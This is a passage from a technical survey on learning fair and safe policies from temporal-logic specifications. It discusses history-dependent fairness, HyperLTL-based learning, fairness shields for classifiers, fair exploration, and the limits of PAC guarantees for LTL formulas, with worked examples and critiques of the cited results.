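Adding up gaps also ignores which country was behind. Alamdari and colleagues therefore offer another measure, which adds up over time the difference between each stakeholder's status and the average. Suppose the monthly deliveries of 20,000 doses go to A, B, B and A. Country A is then 10,000 above the average in month 1 and 10,000 below it in month 3, so its total is zero. Under the A-first plan, country A's total is +40,000 and country B's is −40,000. Both have received the same number of doses by the end, but the totals still include the months when B was behind.

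The score of a policy is the average score of its runs, which matters when the policy is random. A robot that tosses a coin on the first day and then serves only the winning ward gives both wards the same expected number of visits. But every run is very unequal, so its policy gets a low score.

Such history-dependent fairness also occurs in practice. Alamdari and colleagues cite COVAX, the international programme for distributing COVID vaccines, which wanted participating countries to progress at the same rate. Its allocation algorithm took past deliveries into account.

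### When finite memory is enough

A status that depends on the whole history causes the same difficulty for a learner as the order "A, then B", and the solution is again to add memory to the state. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can make the status depend only on the current state and memory if and only if the status function is value-regular. This means that the function has finitely many possible values and, for each value, a finite automaton can recognise the histories that lead to it.

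The proof is short in both directions. If the function is value-regular, the memory can run one automaton for each value in parallel. Exactly one of them accepts at any time, and it identifies the current value. Conversely, if a finite memory is enough, the pairs of state and memory are the states of a finite automaton. To recognise a given value, this automaton accepts in the pairs that have that value.

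The number of visits to each ward is not value-regular, because it has infinitely many possible values. The yes-or-no status "both wards have had equally many visits" is not value-regular either. A finite memory will eventually be in the same state after two different numbers of visits to ward A, and the visits to ward B that follow can match only one of them. The same problem arises with the rule that deliveries to ward B must never outnumber those to ward A.

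Exact counts are possible if every episode has a maximum length, but they take a lot of memory. In one of Alamdari and colleagues' test tasks, a shop gives out up to 100 doughnuts to five customers, so there are more than 96 million possible tallies.

A capped difference needs far less memory. For example, a counter might start at 0, go up by 1 for each visit to ward A and down by 1 for each visit to ward B, but never leave the range from −3 to 3. This counter is value-regular because it has only seven possible values, and each new value depends only on the old one and the latest visit.

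The cap has to apply at every step, so the counter loses any lead beyond 3. After ten visits to ward A and then seven to ward B, ward A is still three visits ahead, but the counter is at −3. Storing the true difference and applying the cap only when it is read would give 3, the correct value. But that version isn't value-regular, because the memory would have to record how far beyond 3 the lead has grown.

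The forgetting does no harm if the designer forbids differences above 3 in either direction. Any visit that would take the counter out of its range leads to a "failed" state, and until that happens the counter equals the true difference. This limit is a safety property that LTL can express, although the formula is long. The doubling schedule violates it at step 12, just as it violated the bounded wait. A robot that obeys the limit gives ward A at least 511 of the first 1,024 visits, compared with 256 under the bounded wait. But it may visit ward B six times in a row, moving from a difference of 3 to −3, whereas the bounded wait allows only three. A designer who cares about both totals and waiting times needs both rules.

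Once the memory provides a label such as "balanced", the fairness formulas are simple. Anytime fairness is G balanced, and periodic fairness is G(month_end → balanced) if a label marks the end of each month. Without that label, LTL can't express "balanced at every twelfth step", for the same reason that it can't express "A at every even step". A finite memory can count to twelve and start again, so value-regular statuses go slightly beyond what LTL can express.

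The theorem covers only the status, not the whole fairness score. If the score depends on how the statuses of different months relate, the best policy may need additional memory. Alamdari and colleagues also developed FairQCM, a learning algorithm for states enlarged with such memory. The next section covers FairQCM.

### Why treating similar people alike needs two runs

Counts compare people who appear in the same run. The requirement that similar people be treated alike often concerns people who never appear in the same run, such as a patient who comes in today and another with the same complaint who could have come instead, and no LTL formula can express that comparison.

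Suppose that in each run one patient arrives, from group 1 or group 2, and a robot brings medicine either promptly or late. A robot that is always prompt treats the groups alike, and so does one that is always late. A third robot discriminates by being prompt for group 1 and late for group 2. Each of its runs is also a run of one of the first two robots. An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, so any formula that holds on every run of the first two robots also holds on every run of the third.

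HyperLTL solves this problem by giving names to runs. A formula starts with quantifiers, ∀τ ("for every run τ") or ∃τ ("for some run τ"), followed by an ordinary LTL formula in which each fact has the name of its run as an index. Equal treatment of equally urgent patients can then be written as

∀τ₁. ∀τ₂. G(urgent_τ₁ ↔ urgent_τ₂) → G(served_τ₁ ↔ served_τ₂)

If two runs have the same urgency at every step, they must also have the same deliveries. The patient's group isn't in the condition, so it can't justify a difference in deliveries. Both impartial robots satisfy the formula. The discriminating robot violates it, because a prompt run for group 1 and a late run for group 2 form a counterexample.

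The formula depends on the designer's view of which facts make two patients similar. If ward or age is a legitimate reason for a different waiting time, the condition has to include it. Chance can also make a robot violate the formula, even if it ignores the patient's group completely. For example, a robot that takes the short way may reach one patient on time and end up in the corridor on the way to the next. A designer could allow a difference of a few steps, or require only that a randomly drawn pair of runs satisfies the formula with high probability.

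### Learning from a HyperLTL formula

*HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) presents HypRL, a method that learns policies from HyperLTL formulas. It trains one policy for each named run and tries to maximise the probability that the runs together satisfy the formula. In the paper's main example, a firefighter and a medic move on a small grid. For every path τ₁ of the firefighter, there should be a path τ₂ of the medic such that the two stay close and the medic never enters a burning cell before the firefighter has reached it. For a burning cell f, the second condition is ¬f_τ₂ U f_τ₁.

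HypRL first removes the "there is" from the formula by Skolemisation, a standard technique in logic. It replaces τ₂ with a function that takes any path of the firefighter and returns a suitable path for the medic. HypRL implements this function as a neural network that chooses the medic's next action based on the firefighter's path so far.

The method then replaces true and false with robustness values, like the margins in signal temporal logic. The condition "gap < 10" has the value 10 − gap, and the logical operators take minima and maxima, as in the graded rewards of Adalat and Belardinelli. If the gap is 2, 7 and 4 at three successive steps, "always gap < 10" has a robustness of 3. The reward after each step is the robustness of the runs up to that point, and a standard algorithm such as PPO learns from these rewards.

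Hsu and colleagues claim to prove that the resulting policies maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. But a policy with higher average robustness can have a lower probability of satisfying it. Suppose one policy has a largest gap of 0 in nine runs out of ten and 15 in the tenth. Its robustness is 10 in the nine runs and −5 in the tenth, so its average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5. Another policy always has a largest gap of 5, so its robustness is always 5. The first policy has the higher average robustness, but it fails the condition in one run out of ten, while the second always satisfies it.

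The quantifier "for every" is also weaker in training than in the logic. HypRL trains the firefighter and the medic together, so the medic only has to cope with the paths the trained firefighter tends to take. Equal treatment is about how one robot treats two patients, so both runs would have to come from the same policy. HypRL's problem statement gives each run its own policy, so a designer would have to add the requirement that they share one.

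The experiments compare HypRL with hand-written rewards and, on four grid maps, with a shield. Two agents had to reach their goals on these maps without colliding. The table shows the average number of steps and collisions after 1,000 training episodes.

| Map | Hand-written rewards | With a shield | HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 steps, 0.19 collisions | 17.4 steps, 0 collisions | 7.6 steps, 0.25 collisions |
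| Pentagon | 36.5 steps, 0.28 collisions | 75.2 steps, 0 collisions | 11.9 steps, 0.53 collisions |
| SUNY | 12.0 steps, 0.01 collisions | 11.5 steps, 0 collisions | 12.5 steps, 0 collisions |
| MIT | 41.3 steps, 0.20 collisions | 33.5 steps, 0 collisions | 23.2 steps, 0 collisions |

HypRL was much faster on three maps, but on two of them it had the most collisions of the three methods. In the wildfire example on a 3 × 3 grid, the medic took 144 steps on average to rescue both victims with HypRL, compared with 787 with PPO and hand-written rewards, although fewer than ten moves would be enough.

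In an additional experiment, Hsu and colleagues also test fairness between two agents that share a single resource on a 4 × 4 grid. An agent gains one unit of energy whenever it reaches the resource. The formula requires that both agents keep getting access (recurrence fairness) and that their energy differs by less than 10 at every step (a capped difference). Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that requiring access "again and again" is odd for a run of 100 steps, but argue that the requirement's robustness value still encourages frequent access.

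After 500 training episodes with HypRL, each agent used the resource about 40 to 45 times per episode, compared with an optimum of 50. The gap between the agents had almost disappeared. PPO did worse with each of four hand-written rewards. One led to the optimal average but left a large gap, and the other three narrowed the gap less than HypRL did.

This test concerns equal sharing between two robots and doesn't involve similar people in different runs. It doesn't need HyperLTL, because both agents act in the same episode and an ordinary LTL formula could express the same limit using a label for the energy gap. The hand-written rewards penalised the gap only once it exceeded 10, while HypRL's robustness value changes with every unit of the gap. HypRL's advantage may therefore come from this more detailed feedback rather than from comparing runs.

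## How have fair policies been learned or enforced?

A robot can make up for past neglect only if its state records which ward it has neglected. Alamdari and colleagues add such a record to the state, but this gives the learner more to learn. The capped counter of visits to ward A minus visits to ward B has seven possible values, and ordinary Q-learning has to find out where every action in the hall leads separately for each value. Their algorithm, FairQCM, avoids most of this repetition.

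### Replaying one trip under other memories

FairQCM updates the Q-table with each real experience and with several counterfactual ones, computed from the same step for other values of the counter. Suppose the reward after each visit is 0 if the counter is at zero and falls by 1 for each unit the counter is away from zero. If the counter is at 1 when the robot drives to ward A, it rises to 2 and the reward is −2. The learner can infer from the same trip that a counter at −2 would have risen to −1, for a reward of −1. Voloshin and colleagues similarly reuse each step for every automaton state, and Toro Icarte and colleagues had already done the same for the states of reward machines.

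The learner has to pick the alternative memories before it sees how the trip ends. Otherwise it could replay only the successful trips by the short way, which would make the short way look safer than it is. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the table converges to the optimal values under this condition and the usual requirement of endless tries. The proof covers fairness scores that are discounted sums of per-step scores, but not their measure in which a later disadvantage cancels an earlier advantage.

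Their first test uses the doughnut shop from the previous section, which bakes one doughnut per step. Each of the five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8, and the server chooses who gets the doughnut. If that customer is absent, the doughnut goes to waste and the reward is 0. Otherwise, the reward is the logarithm of Nash welfare, a product that is largest when the shares are equal:

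log(u₁ + 1) + … + log(u₅ + 1)

where uᵢ is the number of doughnuts customer i has received so far. FairQCM stored all five counts and added 32 counterfactual experiences per step. The other learners were neural networks without counterfactual experiences. One stored the same counts, one subtracted the smallest count from each, one reset the counts to zero whenever they were equal, and one was a recurrent network that formed its own summary of the past. Over ten runs of 1,000 episodes, FairQCM achieved the highest accumulated welfare of the learned policies, and the recurrent network beat some of the others.

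This score depends more on waste than on fairness. The last step earns 15.2 if all five customers have 20 doughnuts, and still earns 14.5 if four have 24 and the fifth has only 4. A wasted doughnut earns nothing, so FairQCM's lead may come partly from wasting fewer doughnuts. FairQCM also trained on batches of 2,048 experiences, while the network with the same memory used batches of 64.

In the second test, a bank grants one loan per step for 40 steps. The applicants form two groups of two, with initial repayment probabilities of 0.5 in group A and 0.9 in group B. Repayment earns the bank 1 and raises the applicant's repayment probability by 0.1, while a default costs the bank 1 and lowers that probability by 0.1. The reward at each step is minus the difference between the two groups' loan totals, with a large penalty if the bank misses a profit margin of 10% at the end. FairQCM stored only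 the difference between the groups and again had the best fairness score. All the methods reached the profit target.

At the initial probabilities, a loan to group A breaks even on average and a loan to group B earns 0.8, so a bank that alternates between the groups expects to earn 0.4 per loan. The profit target therefore conflicts with equal lending only if group A's probabilities fall. The fairness score counts every loan as a benefit, although a default worsens the applicant's record.

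### Letting old allocations fade

Exact totals grow with the length of the run. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, replace them with totals that fade. If u is what a person receives in the current step, the new total is

Z ← γₚZ + u

With γₚ = 1 the memory keeps everything, and with γₚ = 0 it keeps only the current step. For values in between, Z is at most the largest possible u divided by 1 − γₚ, however long the run lasts. If each visit counts as 1, the limit is 10 with γₚ = 0.9, and a visit loses half its weight after about 6.6 steps. With γₚ = 0.99, the limit is 100 and the half-life is about 69 steps.

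The drawback is that some imbalances disappear from the discounted totals before they are corrected. Suppose the robot visits ward A ten times and then only ward B, with γₚ = 0.9. Ward A's total is 6.5 after the ten visits. After five visits to ward B, the totals are 3.8 for A and 4.1 for B, so the robot treats B as the better-served ward even though A has had five more visits.

Kumar and Yeoh argue that an imperfect memory of past allocations is sometimes fairer than a perfect one. If Alice is the only participant for ten steps and then Bob joins, a policy with perfect memory gives Bob everything until he catches up, which penalises Alice for a time when Bob wasn't there. They accept that a complete record matters in long-term healthcare or education funding, where the aim is to correct old disparities.

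A bounded memory can still be infinite. After a single visit, Z takes the values 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, without repeating, so the exact total fails the previous section's condition for finite memory, value-regularity. Rounding Z makes the memory finite, but the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of people. With γₚ = 0.9 and steps of 0.1, there are about 100 values for each person and 10²⁰ combinations for ten people.

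Kumar and Yeoh tested the idea with ten agents and two resources per step. Two of the agents always got a high benefit from a resource, so an allocator that maximised only efficiency would always favour them. They trained the allocator with PPO for a million steps, using episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps. With perfect recall, it learned fair policies for episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than an allocator without memory. With fading memory, it learned fair policies at every episode length. The best γₚ depended on the goal. A value of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but raising the total of the worst-off agent required 0.99.

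They attribute the failure of perfect recall to the growing state space. Their theorem counts grid cells, though, and the neural network doesn't use a grid. Perfect recall may instead have failed because the network handled inputs that grew throughout the episode poorly. The experiment didn't include a memory of differences between agents, like the one in the lending test. Such a memory stays small as long as the policy is fair.

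### Penalising gaps between groups

When several agents learn at once, the designer can also penalise unequal rewards directly. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, subtract such a penalty from PPO's objective. For demographic parity, which here means equal average rewards for two groups, the penalty is

λ(α × gap in past rewards + β × gap in predicted rewards)

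The first gap compares the groups' average totals over the last episode, and the second compares the network's estimates of what each group will still earn. If the averages were 6 and 10, the estimates are 5 and 7, and α = β = 0.5, the penalty is λ(0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2) = 3λ. Other versions of the penalty compare only agents who share some legitimate attribute, or compare each agent with a counterfactual copy whose sensitive attribute has been switched.

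La Malfa and colleagues tested their method in two environments. One is a berry-gathering game in which half the agents can move only every second turn. The other is a simulated hospital where three agents send patients to wards, assign escorts and move doctors between wards, and some patients have impaired mobility. They report fairer policies than plain PPO and performance similar to that of two earlier fair-learning methods, with some loss of efficiency. Inequality across the whole population didn't increase.

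Like a fixed penalty for violations, this discourages a gap without limiting it. Equal averages can also hide large differences within a group. If one slow agent earns 12 and another earns 0, their average is 6, the same as in a group where everyone earns 6.

### Overriding a biased classifier

A limit that holds on every run needs a different method. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, place a component between a deployed classifier and the people it judges. For each person, the shield observes the group, the classifier's recommendation to accept or reject, and the cost of changing that recommendation. It then makes the final decision. After a fixed number of decisions T, the difference between the groups' acceptance rates must be at most a bias threshold κ. (If one group never appears, the bias counts as zero.)

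The shield needs four counters: how many people from each group have appeared and how many of them it has accepted. An algorithm works backwards from the last decision. A final count has a value v of 0 if it is fair and ∞ if it isn't. For earlier counts, v is the average over the possible next persons of

min(v after following the recommendation, v after overriding it + cost)

In an example with T = 4 and κ = 0.5, each person comes from group X or group Y with equal probability, and the classifier recommends accepting everyone from X and rejecting everyone from Y. Each override costs 1. Without a shield, the bias is 1 whenever both groups appear, which happens in 14 of the 16 possible sequences.

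The table starts with the last decision. "X 2/2, Y 0/1" means the shield has accepted both people from X and rejected the only person from Y.

| After three decisions | If X comes next | If Y comes next | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| X 3/3 or X 2/3 | follow | override | 0.5 |
| X 1/3 | follow | follow | 0 |
| X 2/2, Y 1/1 | follow | follow | 0 |
| X 2/2, Y 0/1 | no fair choice | override | ∞ |
| X 1/2, Y 1/1 | follow | follow | 0 |
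| X 1/2, Y 0/1 | override | follow | 0.5 |
| X 1/1, Y 2/2 | follow | follow | 0 |
| X 1/1, Y 1/2 | follow | override | 0.5 |
| X 1/1, Y 0/2 | override | no fair choice | ∞ |

In the fourth row, another person from X would bring X's acceptance rate to 2/3 or 1 while Y's is 0, so both choices break the limit. The shield has to avoid this count, and the infinite value makes sure that it does. These values give the ones for two decisions:

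| After two decisions | If X comes next | If Y comes next | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| X 2/2 | follow: 0.5 | override: 1 + 0 | 0.75 |
| X 1/2 | follow: 0.5 | follow: 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X 1/1, Y 1/1 | follow: 0 | follow: 0.5 | 0.25 |
| X 1/1, Y 0/1 | override: 1 + 0.5 | override: 1 + 0.5 | 1.5 |

Suppose the shield has accepted a first person from X. If X comes next, following leads to 0.75 overrides on average and overriding leads to 1 + 0.5, so the shield follows. If Y comes next, following leads to 1.5 and overriding leads to 1 + 0.25, so the shield overrides and accepts the person from Y, even though it could still reach a fair result by rejecting them. The expected number of overrides after the first acceptance is therefore (0.75 + 1.25)/2 = 1. Rejecting the first person would give 1.375 by the same method. The case in which Y comes first is symmetric, so the best shield makes one override on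 average.

If the sequence is X, Y, Y, Y, the shield accepts the first two people, rejects the third and accepts the fourth. The final acceptance rates are 1 for X and 2/3 for Y, which is within the limit. But the third person may have been just as qualified as the second and fourth. A limit on group rates doesn't require the shield to treat similar people alike, and here it rejects the third person because of their place in the queue.

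The counters make the calculation feasible. With two groups, two recommendations and two decisions, four steps can produce 4,096 histories but only 35 different sets of final counts. For T = 100 steps, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ histories but only about 4.6 million sets of counts across all steps. With p counters, the time needed grows at most in proportion to Tᵖ times the number of possible inputs.

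The shield needs the probability of each input to minimise the cost. The fairness guarantee doesn't depend on those probabilities, because a count gets a finite value only if the shield can finish fairly whoever comes next. Such a policy always exists, since a shield that accepts everyone has no bias. With a very strict threshold, the shield may have to do something close to this. If κ is below 1/T and everyone so far has come from one group, the shield must have treated them all the same, in case the last person comes from the other group.

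Cano and colleagues tested the shields on classifiers trained on four public datasets about income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing. Without a shield, the classifiers broke the limit for acceptance rates in 44% of cases (T = 100) and the limit for equal opportunity in 65% (T = 75). Equal opportunity compares acceptance rates only among people who turn out to have deserved a positive decision. With the shield, no run broke either limit, and computing a shield took less than two seconds.

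They describe the loss of accuracy as small in most cases. With κ = 0.1, this is true for acceptance rates, where the average loss was at most 8.7%. For equal opportunity, the average loss was above 8% in six of the seven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, and for gender in the German credit data it was between 52% and 54%. One likely reason is that the shield receives information on whether a person deserved acceptance only after its decision, so it has to allow for both possibilities.

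### When the counts carry over

A company may have to pass a fairness check every quarter, based on all its decisions so far. Restarting the same shield each quarter isn't enough. Suppose 1 person from X and 99 from Y apply in the first quarter, and the shield rejects them all. In the second quarter, 99 people from X and 1 from Y apply, and it accepts them all. Each quarter has a bias of zero, but over both quarters the acceptance rate is 99% for X and 1% for Y.

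The fixed-horizon shield starts with empty counters and can always fall back on treating everyone the same. A periodic shield inherits decisions that it can no longer change, and a single person can shift the rate of a rare group by a lot. In an example adapted from Cano and colleagues, the shield has accepted 1 of 2 people from X and 49 of 98 from Y, and κ is 0.05. The next 99 people all come from Y. If the 100th does too, Y's rate must end up close to 1/2. If the 100th comes from X, X's rate becomes 1/3 or 2/3, and Y's rate has to be close to one of those instead. The shield can't prepare for both. (The original example has κ = 0.1, but then a rate of 42% for Y would work in either case.)

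Cano and colleagues therefore prove periodic fairness only under assumptions about how often each group appears. They compare three shields:

- Static-Fair restarts the same shield every period. Its guarantee requires both groups to appear equally often in every period.
- Static-BW keeps each group's acceptance rate within a fixed band no wider than κ. The combined rate over several periods then stays in the band too. For a band of width 0.1, each group must appear at least ten times per period, because with fewer people there may be no possible rate inside the band.
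- Dynamic recomputes the shield before each period from the counts so far. It requires both groups to have appeared often enough in total.

If its assumption fails, Static-BW or Dynamic stops intervening. The test covered ten periods of 50 decisions each.

| Shield | Acceptance rates: assumption held | Acceptance rates: fair | Equal opportunity: assumption held | Equal opportunity: fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
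| Static-Fair | 0% | 95.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Static-BW | 43.8% | 83.1% | 4.1% | 56.4% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 100% | 49.8% | 100% |

Static-Fair did well even though its assumption never held, so the assumption is much stricter than necessary for these datasets. However, these results are evidence about typical applicants and don't guarantee that Static-Fair will do well in every run.

All these shields are applied to trained classifiers. Their calculation also assumes that decisions don't affect who appears next. This assumption fails for a delivery robot, because each choice changes where it is. Cano and colleagues expect the recursion could handle such effects but leave this to future work.

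### Fairness at every step of learning

A fair final policy does not help people whom the agent treated unfairly during training. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph et al., 2016) therefore requires fairness throughout learning. Actions represent choices that affect people, such as which group of applicants a company recruits from. The learner may choose one action with a higher probability than another only if the first action has a higher true long-term value. This must hold at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ over what the learner has seen so far.

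The optimal policy can satisfy this definition, but the learner doesn't know the true values at the start. For example, in a chain of n states, each state could have one action that leads a step forward and another that leads back to the beginning. Every state has a reward of 0.5 except the last, whose reward is either 0.5 or 1. If the last reward is 0.5, both actions are equally good everywhere. The learner can't rule this out until it reaches the end, so it must choose both actions with equal probability until then.

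With 20 states, a fair learner that cannot favour the forward action needs 19 forward moves in a row, which takes about a million steps on average. A learner that could favour that action would need 19 steps. Allowing small differences in probability doesn't help enough, since a learner that may choose "forward" 55% of the time still needs about 190,000 steps. Jabbari and colleagues prove that with n states and k actions, a fair learner can need on the order of kⁿ steps to come close to the optimal policy.

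They instead relax the comparison of values. Under approximate-action fairness, the learner may favour an action over another if its value is at most α lower. The algorithm Fair-E³ moves at random in unknown states, those for which it lacks good estimates. In other states, it uses only actions whose estimated values are close to the best. From these actions it builds one policy for reaching unknown states and another for collecting rewards. It follows the first if that policy is likely enough to succeed.

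Fair-E³ needs time polynomial in the number of states, but that time also grows with the factor k^(1/(1−γ)), where k is the number of actions. With two actions, this factor is about 1,000 for γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99. Jabbari and colleagues prove that every learner with this kind of fairness needs time exponential in 1/(1 − γ), so this kind of fairness is practical only for short planning horizons.

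The definition itself also has a weakness, because it compares only the actions available at the moment. If visits to ward B are worth slightly more than visits to ward A, the robot may always go to ward B, which satisfies the definition but violates G F A.

### Safety and fairness together

None of these methods starts from a temporal formula, and they promise fairness in different senses.

| Method | Memory used for fairness | Where fairness holds |
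|---|---|---|
| FairQCM | finite memory, updated like an automaton | on average over runs |
| Past-discounted memory | one fading total per person, finite only after rounding | on average over runs |
| PPO with a fairness penalty | none | smaller average gaps, without a guarantee |
| Fairness shield | counters, finite for a fixed horizon | on every run at the horizon; at later checks only under assumptions |
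| Fair-E³ | none, apart from its estimates of the environment | at every decision, with high probability |

They also don't enforce a safety rule such as G ¬unsafe. *Towards Responsible AI* develops safety shields and fairness shields in separate chapters and describes both within one general framework.

The safety game from the section on shields could in principle handle both of the delivery robot's requirements. A cap of three on the difference in visits is a safety property, so the designer can combine it with G ¬unsafe and compute one shield for both. That shield would block the short way to ward B and leave the long way open, so the robot could serve both wards. If building work closed the long way, the robot could no longer reach ward B safely. It would make three trips to ward A and then have to wait in the hall forever. If it had no action for waiting, the game would have no winning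 strategy. Two shields computed separately could miss this problem, because one might require a visit to ward B while the other blocked the only route.

The conflict between safety and fairness is sharper during learning. The cautious agent avoids actions it estimates to be risky, while exact fairness, as Jabbari and colleagues define it, forbids it from favouring any action until it is confident about the actions' long-term values. If the robot estimates that the floor on the way to one ward may be slippery, caution keeps it away from that ward, but exact fairness requires it to go there as often as to the other.

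## Can finite experience prove that a policy satisfies a formula?

A hospital that has trained its robot for 100,000 steps will want to know how far the resulting policy is from the best one. For discounted rewards, some algorithms come with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the guarantee gives a number of samples after which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy is ε-optimal, meaning that its value is at most ε below the best possible value. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

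With an LTL formula, a policy's value is its satisfaction probability. In their 2021 paper, Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula has an efficient PAC guarantee for every environment if and only if it is finitary, which means that some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. ("Efficient" means that the number of samples grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.)

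### Two environments that look the same

The core of the proof uses the formula F goal and two environments that mirror each other. Each has three states: start, goal and trap. At the start, the robot can press a left or a right button. Once it reaches the goal or the trap, it can never leave.

| Environment | Left button | Right button |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | goal with probability p, otherwise start | trap with probability p, otherwise start |
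| 2 | trap with probability p, otherwise start | goal with probability p, otherwise start |

A robot that always presses left reaches the goal with probability 1 in environment 1, however small p is, but ends up in the trap with probability 1 in environment 2.

When the robot leaves the start, the button it has just pressed leads to the goal in one environment and to the trap in the other. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to 1, so for ε below 1/2 no policy is ε-optimal in both. Until the robot leaves the start, the learner's data are equally likely in both environments. A learner that chooses a policy from these data therefore has, in at least one of the environments, probability at least 1/2 of choosing a policy that is not ε-optimal there.

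The chance that N samples contain no exit from the start is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. The learner therefore fails in one of the environments with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. Reducing this to δ takes

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. If p is one in a million, 100,000 samples have at most a 9.5% chance of including an exit, so the learner fails in one of the environments at least 45% of the time. For δ = 0.1 it needs at least 1.6 million samples, and if p is one in a billion, 1.6 billion. The numbers of states and actions stay the same throughout, so no bound that depends only on them, ε and δ can cover every p. A simulator that can start the robot in any state doesn't help either, because only an exit from the start distinguishes the two environments.

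### Avoiding, serving and meeting deadlines

The formula G ¬trap ("never reach the trap") fails in the same way. In both environments, every policy eventually reaches the goal or the trap with probability 1, so the probability of avoiding the trap equals the probability of reaching the goal, and the same lower bound applies.

For "serve ward B again and again", G F B, only the labels have to change. If the start and the goal are labeled {B} and the trap is labeled {}, a run that reaches the goal satisfies G F B, and one that reaches the trap violates it. This works because a robot that has visited ward B a thousand times can still stop visiting it for good. Yang and colleagues prove that every non-finitary formula has a run of this kind. The run satisfies or violates the formula if it continues as before, but a different continuation can reverse the result after any number of steps. *A Framework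 for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) independently proves that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas as a class, while Yang and colleagues' proof covers each non-finitary formula separately.

Finitary formulas are different because rare events hardly matter within a fixed number of steps. If the robot has to reach the goal within three steps and p is one in a million, the best policy succeeds about three times in a million and the worst never does. Both are ε-optimal for any reasonable ε, so the learner doesn't need to know which button is which. For the general proof, Yang and colleagues turn the formula into a reward over H steps, where H is the number of steps needed to determine whether the formula holds, and apply a known algorithm. Parts of the algorithm's sample bound grow with H³ and parts with H⁴, so doubling H can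 multiply the bound by up to 16.

Deadlines can fall on either side of the line:

| Requirement | PAC guarantee in every environment? |
|---|---|
| reach ward B within three steps of the start | yes |
| deliver within three steps of every request | no |
| deliver within three steps of every request in the first 1,000 steps | yes |
| never enter the corridor | no |
| stay out of the corridor for 1,000 steps | yes |
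| serve both wards again and again | no |
| serve both wards in each of the first ten 100-step periods | yes |

The formula that sets a deadline for every request has no guarantee because it begins with "always". The same is true of the formulas for bounded waits and capped differences that made the robot's visits more equal. A robot that works in shifts of 1,000 steps can use the finitary versions of these formulas, but the tolerance ε then applies to each shift. If a perfectly safe policy exists, a learned policy that has an accident in 1% of shifts meets the guarantee for ε = 0.01.

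### Right eventually, but nobody knows when

LCRL's claim that its policy converges to the best one in the limit doesn't contradict the theorem. For any fixed p, (1 − p)ᴺ tends to 0 as N grows, so the learner will eventually see an exit and learn which button to press. But the number of samples needed grows without bound as p approaches 0, so no single number is enough for every environment.

LCRL's limit also requires a suitable discount factor, which a designer can't know in advance (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, 2024).

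*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) presents an algorithm for formulas like F goal that needs no discount factor. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that every possible transition has probability at least 1/2ᵏ, and collects enough samples for a PAC guarantee under this assumption, with ε = δ = 1/2ᵏ. If p is one in a million, the assumption holds only from stage 20 on. In the mirror environments, each stage from then on produces the best policy with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so the chance that any of these stages produces a worse one is below two in a million.

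In general, ε also has to fall below the gap between the best policy and the next best. Palasamudram and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, only finitely many stages produce a suboptimal policy. But someone who stops after stage 12 can't tell whether the algorithm has passed the decisive stage, because that depends on the unknown probabilities.

Existing algorithms behave as the theorem predicts. Yang and colleagues tested 15 of them, combining three learning rules with five ways of deriving rewards from a formula. The reward methods came from work by Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues, so LCRL was not tested. In the mirror environments, p ranged from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. With enough samples, the algorithms almost always came within 0.1 of the best value, but the number needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell. The theoretical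 minimum rises from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to 1,609 at p = 0.001. A grid with traps gave similar results. A designer who doesn't know p therefore can't tell how many samples are enough.

### What prior knowledge adds

A finite log can provide evidence about an infinite run if the designer knows a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, usually called p_min. Suppose p_min is 0.1, so every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 0.1. If an action could lead to the corridor, the chance of taking it 44 times without reaching the corridor would be below 1%, since 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097. After 44 attempts that don't reach the corridor, the designer can therefore be fairly confident that the action never leads there. The log can't confirm the bound, because an even rarer outcome may not have happened yet.

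In 2014, Brázdil and colleagues presented a PAC algorithm that requires a known p_min. In 2019, Ashok and colleagues also used a known p_min, in a method that stops after a set time and reports the smallest ε it can guarantee by then. In the worst case, ε is 1, which guarantees nothing.

The designer may instead know the environment's graph, which shows the possible outcomes of each action without their probabilities. As Palasamudram and colleagues note, the graph alone determines the states from which some policy can satisfy a formula with probability 1. For the hospital patrol, the designer only needs to know that the short way can end in the corridor and the long way can't.

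Knowing the graph would also settle the choice in the mirror environments, but not in general. Suppose each button can lead to either the goal or the trap, with nine in ten exits leading to the goal for one button and nine in ten leading to the trap for the other. Swapping the buttons doesn't change the graph, so the learner again has to wait for rare exits.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) assumes a limit on how long a run takes to reveal its long-term behaviour. Under a fixed policy on the product MDP, a run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The ε-recurrence time of the policy is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state in such a group at least twice. The ε-recurrence time of the whole environment is the largest such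 T over all policies that fix one action per state.

If T is known, a designer can test a finished policy by running it repeatedly for T steps each time and checking whether the states it keeps revisiting satisfy the formula. With ε and δ both set to 0.05, 738 runs are enough to estimate the satisfaction probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

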